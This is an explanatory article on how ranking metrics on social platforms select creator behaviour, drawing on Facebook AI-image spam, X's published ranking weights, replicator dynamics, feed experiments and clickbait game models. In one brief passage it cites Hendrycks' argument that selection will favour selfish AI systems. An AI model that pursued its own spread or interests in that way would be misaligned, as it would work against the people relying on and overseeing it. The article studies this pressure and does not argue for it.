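# How ranking and visibility metrics select the behaviour of content creators and AI agents

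## How a metric becomes a selection pressure

Social media platforms, search engines and catalogues of software tools hold far more items than anyone can look through, so they rank them by a metric, such as predicted clicks, votes or downloads. A *creator* is any human or machine that makes these items, and one whose item ranks high gains a *visibility reward* in views, followers or money. Researchers who study these systems often borrow the language of evolution. An item that does well tends to lead to more imitations and sequels than one that does badly, so over time the metric changes what creators make as well as what audiences see. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act in several steps towards a goal. Agents now publish posts and compete for users, and the people who build and use them keep some versions and drop others.

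PetaPixel's *This Same Bizarre AI Image Keeps Getting Shared on Facebook* (2023) reports that in the summer of 2023 Michael Jones, a chainsaw sculptor based in Britain, posted videos and photographs on Facebook of a German shepherd he had carved from wood. By the end of the year, dozens of Facebook Pages had posted AI-generated versions of the scene. 404 Media's *Facebook Is Being Overrun With Stolen, AI-Generated Images* describes a man beside a wooden dog in each version, with the man and dog changing nearly every time. One version had 1,300 likes, while another had more than a million.

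The format then spread. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, and found wood carvings on 19 of them and houses or cabins on 43. Variants of the caption "Made it with my own hands" appeared on Pages with no visible connection to each other, and on images they did not fit. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, carried the caption and drew 209,000 reactions. Several Pages that predated the image generators had once posted mostly clickbait links. When the generators became easy to get, these Pages switched to AI images and posted more often. 404 Media later described a further shift, from cabins and kitchens that looked "slightly off" to shrimp Jesus and deformed celebrities.

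DiResta and Goldstein deliberately chose Pages that posted AI images, so their counts don't measure how common such images were on Facebook as a whole. Some of the Pages had the same operators, so a caption they shared may be one person's habit rather than imitation. Others had sudden jumps in followers, which suggest that part of their popularity was fake.

### The ranking formula

People did not have to follow these Pages to see the pictures. Posts from sources that the viewer had no connection to made up 8% of Facebook feed views in the second quarter of 2021 and 24% in the third quarter of 2023, and DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the feed spread the AI pictures because people were likely to react to them. The general name for ordering items by how likely users are to click, watch, like, reply to or share them is *engagement-based ranking*. A platform trains models to predict, for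 one viewer and one candidate post, the probability of each action. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like, and w₁ the weight the platform puts on likes. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) gives this formula for Instagram's feed, though the working version also multiplies some groups of terms together. Meta sets Instagram's weights with an automated search that tries values on live users and looks for those that do best on a few company-level targets. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same core in LinkedIn's feed, where the predicted actions include staying on a post beyond a set time.

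Platforms rarely publish their ranking weights. X, formerly Twitter, did so in 2023 and again in August 2026, the second time with far more of the surrounding code, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the 2026 release, counts about sixty predicted actions. It lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for reporting the post. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action and does not count likes or reports already received. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the total, so a reply weight ten times the like weight does not make one reply worth ten likes. Outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run the published settings.

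Since that release, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other, raising it from 5 to 20. Suppose two such posts are candidates for the same viewer, with invented probabilities, and only likes and replies count.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score at reply weight 5 | Score at reply weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
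| B: provocative question | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

At the old reply weight of 5, the photograph ranks first with a score of 0.15 (0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01). At the new weight, the question ranks first by a wide margin. The order changes once the reply weight passes 7, even though the posts and the viewer are the same.

A higher score does not translate into views at any fixed rate. In the algorithm released in 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the post, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. X today makes several adjustments after calculating the sum. For instance, posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, and each further post by the same author counts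 for less. The weights also change. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5 against the same 0.5 for a like, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a hobbyist's analysis of the code. Creators are therefore adapting to a formula they mostly cannot see, and it may have changed by the time they work it out.

### Conditions for selection

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape the evolution of systems, biological or artificial, "by influencing adaptation to the environment's demands". A footnote distinguishes these from competitive pressures, which can be present even where adaptation is impossible. The two posts above show the difference. They compete for the top slot, and a new reply weight immediately changes which one wins. If both creators keep posting exactly what they posted before, the new weight changes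 only which posts viewers see. There is selection pressure in the paper's sense only if how one batch of posts performs can affect what is in the next.

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks (2023) summarises in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*: variation among individuals, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (variants spread at different rates). None of these requires genes. Hendrycks also argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, but the conditions alone don't determine which traits spread.

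Human creators differ widely in their subjects, captions, formats and posting times. Image generators let them produce many variants with little effort, such as the many images of wooden dogs. AI agents differ in their underlying models, instructions, memories and tools, and Hendrycks expects future agents to differ in goals and planning ability as well.

Retention requires only that each iteration resemble the last, according to Hendrycks. People doubt this condition more often than the others outside biology because posts do not have offspring, but imitation produces the resemblance, as does a creator repeating last week's success. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (2026), a study of AI-made football pictures, separates reposting an image from reusing its convention to make a new one. Reusing the convention with a different man and a different dog produces new variants for selection to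 act on, which exact reposts do not. A stored memory, a copied prompt, or a new model built on an old one may preserve an AI agent's behaviour. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse datasets and training environments that worked before.

The metric affects the remaining condition, differences in fitness. A behaviour's *fitness* is the rate at which creators or agents keep, copy or reproduce it, relative to its rivals. Rank affects fitness through views and money, but a behaviour can rank highly and still have low fitness. For example, if a picture gets a million likes but nobody imitates it and its author stops posting, the behaviour that produced it does not continue. An agent's behaviour succeeds when users install the agent or keep using it, or when a developer builds the next version on it.

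### Four routes from metric to population

*Learning from feedback* needs only one creator. Someone who tries several formats and repeats the one that gets the best numbers changes the mix of posts without looking at anybody else's. An interviewee in OPB's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here’s why* (2024) suspects that many of the Facebook Pages belonged to ordinary creators who had noticed that AI images attracted an audience.

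*Imitation* lets a rival skip the experiment, since the winning post and its like count are public. The recurring captions on unconnected Pages look like imitation. Companies also copy each other. Hendrycks cites competitors who copied TikTok by pushing short clips at their own users, and OPB reports that Facebook doubled the number of posts it recommends as it tried to keep up with changes that TikTok had pioneered. Platforms are therefore also a population under selection, and ranking methods can spread among them.

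Through *entry and exit*, the population of creators can change even if no individual creator does. Facebook's bonus programme paid creators whose posts went viral, and Futurism describes a YouTuber, Gyan Abhishek, teaching viewers to set up Pages of AI images to collect the money. Other newcomers took over existing audiences. Fifty of the Pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied had changed their names. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers until December 2023, when it became "Life Nature", started posting AI pictures and gained some 300,000 followers in a week. Creators whose work no longer reaches anyone may leave, and platforms remove some creators. Meta told DiResta and Goldstein that it had acted against inauthentic behaviour among the Pages in their sample.

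The fourth route, *training and replacement by developers*, applies only to AI. Hammond and colleagues regard gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on a training objective, as the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest systems. Developers and users also discard agents that perform badly in use. *Physics of RL* treats training as a competition between ways of reasoning within a single model. In its simplified mathematical model, an initially rare way of reasoning can dominate after reinforcement learning (training by reward) if the training tasks are diverse enough.

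A rise in a tactic's share of posts from 10% to 40% could come from any of these routes, and telling them apart requires records of individual accounts. Under learning and imitation, the same accounts change their behaviour, and an imitator should change after seeing the winner. Under entry and exit, the old accounts behave as before and the change comes from newcomers. A developer's update should shift every agent that runs on the model at the same time. It can also be much faster than the other routes, since one new version may change the behaviour of thousands of agents overnight.

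### The replicator equation, worked through

The simplest model of the process is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of posts that use some tactic, f the fitness of the tactic and g the fitness of everything else. One round later the share is

x′ = x·f / (x·f + (1 − x)·g)

The denominator is the average fitness of the whole population, so a tactic's share grows if its fitness is above average. For example, a tactic might start in 10% of posts, with fitness 1.2 against 1.0 for the rest. After one round its weight is 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12, the rest keep 0.90, and its new share is 0.12/1.02, or 11.8%. Over many rounds it is easier to track the odds (tactic to non-tactic), which start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds the odds have grown by a factor of 6.19 to 0.69, which is a share of 41%. After twenty rounds the factor is 38.3 and the share is 81%. The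 tactic becomes the majority in the thirteenth round.

Creators in this calculation do not have to understand the metric. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the continuous-time version to two types of trader and notes that they need not optimise either, because imitation and capital flows increase the share of whichever behaviour performs relatively well. The equation also describes one individual's trial and error if x is the probability that they pick the tactic, a result that *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits to Börgers and Sarin and to Sato and Crutchfield. A good fit to the curve is therefore weak evidence about which process produced it.

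The figures of 41% and 81% depend on the tactic's fitness staying at 1.2 however common it becomes, and on every copy being faithful. The table relaxes these assumptions separately. In the middle column, one copy in ten fails and produces an ordinary post. In the last column, copying is perfect but the tactic's fitness is 1.2 − 0.4x, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads and disappears when half of all posts use it.

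| Round | Fixed fitness, faithful copying | One copy in ten fails | Advantage fades with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 22% | 13% | 18% |
| 10 | 41% | 17% | 27% |
| 20 | 81% | 24% | 41% |
| 30 | 96% | 31% | 47% |
| Long run | 100% | 40% | 50% |

Even a modest rate of failed copying cancels much of a tactic's growth. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the Price equation to traits that people pick up by imitation. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term (whether those with the trait leave more descendants) and a transmission term (whether the descendants still have it). In the first round of the middle column, selection adds 1.76 percentage points and faulty copying subtracts 1.18. If one copy in six failed, the tactic would not spread at all.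 A caption is much easier to copy than a comedian's timing, so on this model the tactics that come to dominate a platform will be partly those that are simple to reproduce, whatever their appeal to the audience.

A tactic's advantage probably fades in most cases as the tactic spreads, because audiences tire of a format and platforms limit repetition. After scoring posts, X's ranker marks down those that resemble one another too closely. Instagram announced in 2024 that it would favour the original among posts it identified as identical. Instagram's rule penalises reposts but not altered copies, which gives creators a reason to alter what they copy. When advantages fade as a tactic spreads, the tactic can settle at a stable share and never take over.

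Fitness can also change when a platform adjusts its weights. If this happens after round ten of the original example and the tactic's fitness drops from 1.2 to 0.8, ten more rounds reduce the tactic's share from 41% to 7%. A more basic problem, raised in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026), is that standard replicator models take fitness as given when it can depend on how the agents learn. The equation also leaves out chance. In a community of twenty creators, 10% is two people, and both may quit for reasons unrelated to rank.

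### The gap between the metric and its purpose

Selection works the same way whether or not the metric measures anything worth having. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a poorer guide to whatever it stood for once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart first put forward a version of the law in the 1970s, about monetary statistics. Platforms use likes and replies as proxies for interest or enjoyment, which nobody can observe directly.

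Some of the gap exists before any creator adapts. Chen and colleagues report that, on Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to favour, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of what is good for someone, but a correlation near zero makes it hard to believe that the engagement score tracks what users would choose on reflection.

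Adaptation then widens the gap, because any way of raising the number will spread, even if it does not serve the number's purpose. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", posts written to provoke, and that the company knew angry replies were causing it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him explaining the extra reply weight for friends' posts as a remedy. A reply from a friend is more likely to be part of a conversation than an angry response to a stranger. The wooden dogs on Facebook had created a similar gap. One commenter told a sculptor who did not exist, "You have an AMAZING talent!", and the comment still counted as engagement.

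## Which posts engagement ranking makes visible

A post can spread only if the platform shows it to people, and platforms use several steps to choose which posts appear in a feed. X's feed is the easiest to follow from start to finish because X has published its code.

### A post's path through the feed

Suppose someone with 800 followers posts a photograph of a heron on X. The For You feed, X's default feed, can find the post for a viewer in two ways. If the viewer follows the photographer, the feed takes it from a store of recent posts by followed accounts. Otherwise, a retrieval model has to select it by comparing a numerical summary of the post with one of the viewer, based partly on the viewer's recent behaviour. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the pool contains a few thousand candidates per request, so most of that day's posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow drop out before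 scoring starts.

According to the description X (2026) published with its May release, a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then ranks both kinds of candidate together. It predicts how likely the viewer is to take each action, and the weighted sum described earlier turns these predictions into a score. The model compares each candidate only with the viewer's history, so the other candidates affect the heron's position but not its score.

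Mick, who read X's code with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a release from after 24 November 2026 gives a like a weight of 0.708. Marking a post "not interested" has a weight of −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. With these weights, a 50% chance that a viewer likes a post adds 0.35 points to its score, while a 1% chance that the viewer marks it "not interested" subtracts 0.56. A post that provokes many likes can therefore still lose points if a few viewers ask to see less of the same.

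After some further adjustments, the August code selects 50 posts and displays 35. The other 15 are spares in case some posts fail a final set of visibility checks. These checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If the user follows the photographer, the heron post skips 26 of them. The software that places advertisements may then change the order again.

The viewer may like the picture, reply, follow the photographer or scroll past, and the platform uses that response to choose later feeds. Platforms differ in which responses matter most. In *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on three platforms. They found that likes and viewing had the strongest influence on YouTube's homepage, while community subscriptions drove almost all personalisation on Reddit. X's feed responded only weakly to most actions, and following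 an account had the most noticeable effect.

Finally, the platform trains its models on the accumulated responses, but each viewer's responses cover only the posts the feed showed them. If a model wrongly predicts that a viewer dislikes birds, the feed will show that viewer few posts about birds, and the platform will collect little evidence of the error.

### Early votes and high positions

Popular items get more attention, which makes them more popular still. Social scientists call this *cumulative advantage*, and it can produce large differences between items of equal quality. Pólya's urn is a standard mathematical example. Two identical posts start with one vote each, and every later voter picks a post with probability equal to its current share of the votes. The shares eventually settle, and every final split is equally likely, so 90 to 10 is as likely as 50 to 50. If one post starts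 with two votes instead of one, it finishes ahead in three out of four runs.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested a similar process with real listeners in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could hear and download 48 songs by little-known bands. One group saw no information about other people's choices. Everyone else joined one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads, yet they produced different hits. A song that ranked 26th with the uninfluenced group came first in one world and 40th in another. Downloads were also more unequal in these worlds than in the uninfluenced group, particularly when the site listed the songs by popularity. Quality still limited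 luck somewhat, since the songs that the uninfluenced group liked best seldom did badly and the ones it liked least seldom did well.

The music site's ranked list mixed two influences, the visible count and the position on the page. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) isolated the effect of the count by using a news site that did not order comments by popularity. In an experiment with about 101,000 comments, they gave a single upvote to a random selection of new comments. The next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote these comments than untouched ones, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. A random downvote had no comparable effect because other users tended to correct it.

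Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the effect of position from that of vote counts on a trending feed. They took screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's front page for visitors who have not logged in, and rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions. Each of 585 participants chose up to three posts to read from each of three screenshots, and about half saw upvote and comment counts. The odds of choosing a post were roughly 40% lower in the bottom half of the list than at the top. In the raw data, the first position received 13% of all choices and each of the last five received between 8% and 10%. Only 27 participants said position had influenced them.

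Visible counts had no significant effect in that experiment, unlike in the news-site study. This may be because a first upvote distinguishes a new comment from its neighbours, whereas every post on r/popular already has many votes, and readers may learn little more from 20,000 votes than from 10,000. Interest in the subject mattered about as much as position. The odds of choosing a post were 40% higher if the participant had listed its topic as an interest. Chan and colleagues fixed the order in advance, so participants' choices could not move a post up or down, and the experiment measured the advantage of a high position at only one moment. How far that advantage compounds depends on how strongly the platform's ranking responds to the extra clicks.

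On X, early likes can matter even though the scoring formula does not count them. Mick reports that a post's first like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to find it. The August version of the feed could also lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around position 15. By late November the follower limit was 50,000 and early likes helped decide which new post was lifted, so an author's friends can still help a post get seen.

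### What ranking adds and removes

To see which posts engagement ranking favours, researchers compare an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in a preregistered audit of Twitter. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to a political out-group, and users said that these posts made them feel worse about that out-group. When asked whether they wanted to see each post, users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked.

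*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with American X users in the summer of 2023. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and their chronological feeds, collecting about 268,500 posts from each type of feed.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
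| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The difference in likes is partly circular, since posts collect likes by appearing in many algorithmic feeds. The fall in news is not circular in this way. Ranking removed more than half of the posts from news organisations, a far larger change than the shift in political balance, and largely replaced them with entertainment and posts from activists. Users who wanted to keep up with the news would have had to rely on activists for it more often.

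Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, and the experiment cannot show why. The Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that if right-wing accounts get more reactions through emotional or insulting posts, a model trained on reactions will promote them without anyone at X writing a political preference into the code. Consistent with this, Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. But they also list the owner's preferences among the things their results depend on, and both explanations can be true.

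### Replies and ragebait on X

Replies are a likely reason that engagement-ranked feeds show people posts they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and a browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds. The researchers compared each person's values with those expressed in the posts.

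Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while the algorithm behind the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people used them to engage with posts that went against their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from a reply than from a like. Someone who argues with a post would then see more posts like it to argue with. In an article for Stuff, the researchers explained that the mismatch between amplified posts and users' values was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, which they attribute to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein has also suggested that X may have more right-wing content.

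The study measured a clash of values, not anger, so news reports that described the posts as ragebait went further than the measurements. A person who cares little for tradition and politely answers a post celebrating it would add to the mismatch without being angry. The study was also observational and did not test whether changing the reply weight for some users improved their feeds. The feedback loop is therefore inferred from patterns in the data, though it is plausible given the weights X has published.

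When the study came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier replied, "This is no longer true." 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that a "15x boost" to the reply weight for friends' posts, introduced by X in July, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. The published weight rose only fourfold, so "15x" is probably a loose description of the same change. The reply weight for strangers' posts did not change, so a stranger's provocative post scores as many points as before and ranks lower only when there is a friend's post to place above it.

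In November, X made a more direct change by starting to label posts that appear to push people into replying. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies "are not counted" when the feed ranks such a post. Mick found that the feed looks up these labels for its top 200 candidates, but he could not confirm that the penalty is active because the last switch in the process is missing from the public code. Even if it is active, the label may miss posts that start fights without asking for replies.

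The study's data are from almost two years before the July change, so none of this refutes it. Someone would have to collect the same data again to find out whether the new settings solved the problem.

### Lasting effects of brief exposure

Gauthier and colleagues also paid nearly 5,000 people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged with X. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, but their party loyalties stayed the same. Among those who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed made no significant difference to political attitudes.

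The accounts people followed help to explain the asymmetry. Of the participants who moved to the algorithm, 11.7% later followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so posts from those accounts also appear in their chronological feed. In the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

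This could also be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found no change in political attitudes when researchers switched people to a chronological feed. The explanation isn't certain, because people choose their own starting feed. Those on the chronological setting were older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for personality.

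Recommender systems can also prolong an effect through what they learn. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. To reduce late-night viewing, the platform had 28 celebrities record short clips telling people to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, it added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once one clip had appeared in a user's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted video, compared with the roughly 400 videos the average user gets each day.

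Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group during the campaign week, and eight weeks after the bonus ended it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. The researchers attribute this to the gap in training data. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and seldom showed it to them, so their ordinary behaviour produced no data that would correct the estimate. Their responses to the boosted clip supplied that data. The system then updated its estimates and served them more entertainment, which they stayed up to watch.

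The platform's logs support part of this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of treated users' recommendations rose 3.9% relative to the control group and anime's rose 2.5%, while books' fell 2.4%. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds tended to gain. If the message had only persuaded or amused people, it would probably not have shifted recommendations across dozens of categories for two months. But celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, less than one might expect if the system had mainly learned that people wanted celebrities.

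The effect also seems implausibly large at first. Only about 16% of the treated group saw a clip because of the bonus. If those people account for the whole increase, their late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign week. Because assignment was random, the campaign probably caused the increase, but the evidence for the learning mechanism is the pattern of later recommendations. Retraining the recommender with and without the campaign data would test the mechanism directly.

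Platforms usually judge a change with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users for a short time and compares them with everyone else. A one-week test of the sleep campaign would have measured the immediate rise in viewing but missed the later weeks, when the recommender acted on what it had learned. If the test had measured only whether people watched the clips, the campaign could have been counted as a success.

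### Content already shaped by ranking

Even in a longer test, the users still draw on the same posts as everyone else. squidgetx's *More on experimental equilibrium effects* gives an example from a former employee of an unnamed social media company. An internal report there argued that ranking was good for users, because a small group who had it turned off for a few weeks spent less time on the platform, scrolled past more posts and engaged less with meaningful content. But ranking had for years influenced what creators and the company produced. Creators lose little by publishing a lot of mediocre material when an algorithm picks out the best posts, and the users without ranking suddenly had to sort through that material themselves.

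An experiment that compares ranked and random feeds on a ranked platform can overstate the benefit of ranking. Suppose creators publish 100 posts a day, ten of them good, and the ranked feed shows all ten. A feed of ten random posts would include one good post on average, so the measured benefit of ranking is nine good posts. If the platform had never used ranking, creators might have published only 20 posts a day, ten of them good. Ten random posts would then include five good ones on average, so the real benefit of ranking would be five.

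Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can also underestimate the effect of ranking. If some accounts write hostile posts because ranking rewards such posts, their followers see them in the chronological feed too. The hostility that ranking helped to create then appears in both feeds and cancels out in the comparison. The audit of Twitter and the field experiment on X both compare feeds of posts by people who already knew that an algorithm would rank what they wrote. These studies can show which of those posts the algorithm favours, but they probably understate its total effect on how hostile the platform is.

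A few thousand participants are too small a share of any creator's audience to give the creator a reason to post differently. To measure how creators respond, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole community, such as a country or a language group, and keep the change in place until creators had time to adapt.

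## Models of creators competing for exposure

Experiments on whole communities are hard to arrange, so researchers also use game theory to predict how creators will respond to a ranking rule. In these models, each creator chooses what to make and the platform decides who sees it. The creator earns a reward that depends on the audience, minus the cost of making the item. Researchers then look for an *equilibrium*, a state in which no creator can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The ranking rule encourages whatever creators make at equilibrium.

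### Exposure and engagement games

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, define an *exposure game*, in which creators want as many people as possible to see their work. The platform describes each user's tastes and each item's content with lists of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a match score. It then shows a user item i with probability

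pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ/τ) / [exp(score₁/τ) + … + exp(scoreₙ/τ)]

The *temperature*, τ, determines how strictly the platform follows the scores. If two items score 1 and 0.5, the first gets over 99% of the views at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 1 and 51% at 10. A higher temperature can represent *exploration*, which means showing people some lower-scoring items to find out whether they like them.

A creator's payoff in an exposure game is pᵢ averaged over all users. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) studies *engagement games*, where the payoff also depends on how much each user engages with the item. The payoff in these games is pᵢ times the match score, summed over users. If a prank video reaches 100 people who each watch for 10 seconds, and a lecture reaches 40 people who each watch for a minute, the prank gets more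 exposure but the lecture gets more engagement, with 2,400 seconds of viewing compared with 1,000.

The choice of payoff matters most when the platform gives little weight to match scores. If it shows everyone's work in turn, creators in an exposure game have no reason to make one thing rather than another, while creators in an engagement game would all make whatever has the most total appeal.

### Clickbait and quality

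A platform can also rank by engagement while creators care only about being seen. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse this case. Their creators can raise engagement by investing in quality (q), which viewers like, or by using gaming tricks (g), such as sensational headlines, which viewers dislike. In the paper's simplest version, based on Twitter, the formulas are

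viewer's benefit = q − g/t + a

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks and a is the benefit of a post that took no effort. The effort tricks require, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising engagement with tricks always takes less effort than raising it with quality.

All creators choose q and g at the same time, and then one viewer arrives. The platform discards any item whose benefit to that viewer is negative, because the viewer would refuse it, and recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement. That item's creator receives a payoff of 1, and every creator incurs their own costs whether or not the platform recommends their item.

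Creators would prefer to use only tricks, but viewers would refuse the result, so creators add just enough quality to keep the viewer's benefit from falling below zero. An item with more tricks needs more quality, so at equilibrium the items with more tricks also have higher quality. This holds for any number of creators if all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks and tricks take some effort or money. With several types of viewer, it holds among items that target the same type.

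Creators randomise which item they make, because a rival could beat any fixed choice every time with a slightly more engaging item. Let C(g) be the minimum cost of an acceptable item with g tricks. With P creators and identical viewers, the probability that a creator uses at most g tricks is C(g) raised to the power 1/(P − 1), capped at 1.

For example, take two creators, with t = 1, a = 0 and γ = 0.25. The viewer accepts an item only if its quality q is at least as high as its level of tricks g. The lowest-cost acceptable item with g tricks therefore has q = g and costs 1.25g. At equilibrium, each creator draws g uniformly at random between 0 and 0.8 and sets q = g. The table shows how some choices would do against a rival who follows this strategy.

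| Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Cost | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 50% | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0% (viewer refuses) | −0.43 |

A creator who makes a good post without tricks loses money, because a rival who uses tricks can get the same engagement for less. But viewers leave if a creator uses more tricks than the post's quality makes up for.

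Making tricks more expensive lowers quality, because creators still use them and have less left to spend on anything else. Winning is worth 1, so nobody would spend more than that on an item. If tricks are free, the most expensive item has a quality of 1. At γ = 0.25, its creator spends 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on tricks, and at γ = 0.6 the split is 0.625 and 0.375. The viewer sees the better of the two creators' items, and its average quality falls from 0.67 when tricks are free to 0.53 at γ = 0.25 and 0.42 at γ = 0.6.

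Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. But better quality does not necessarily help viewers. In the example, the viewer's benefit is zero at every value of γ because tricks cancel out all the quality. The next table uses the paper's formulas for the same two creators but sets a = 1, so that even a post made with no effort is mildly pleasant. It also includes the paper's two comparison rules, ranking by quality alone and choosing at random among acceptable items.

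| Ranking rule | Average quality seen | Average tricks seen | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, γ = 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

As tricks become easier, quality improves but the viewer's benefit falls slightly, because the harm from the extra tricks outweighs the gain from the extra quality. The case for publishing the metric is therefore weaker than the result about quality suggests.

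Random choice is much better for viewers than engagement ranking here because, although it gives creators no reason to make an effort, it also gives them no reason to use tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is always better for viewers in this version of the model if viewers are identical and a is positive. When viewers differ in their tolerance, either rule can be better. In the table, ranking by quality is best for viewers, but a platform usually cannot observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest approximating it with occasional feedback from users.

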